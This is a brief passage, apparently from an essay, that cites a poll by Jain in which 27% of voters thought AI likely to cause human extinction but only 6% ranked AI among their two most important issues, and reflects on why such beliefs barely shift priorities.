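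This may be part of why believing that extinction is likely has so little effect on people's priorities. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely and still ranked at least two other problems above it.
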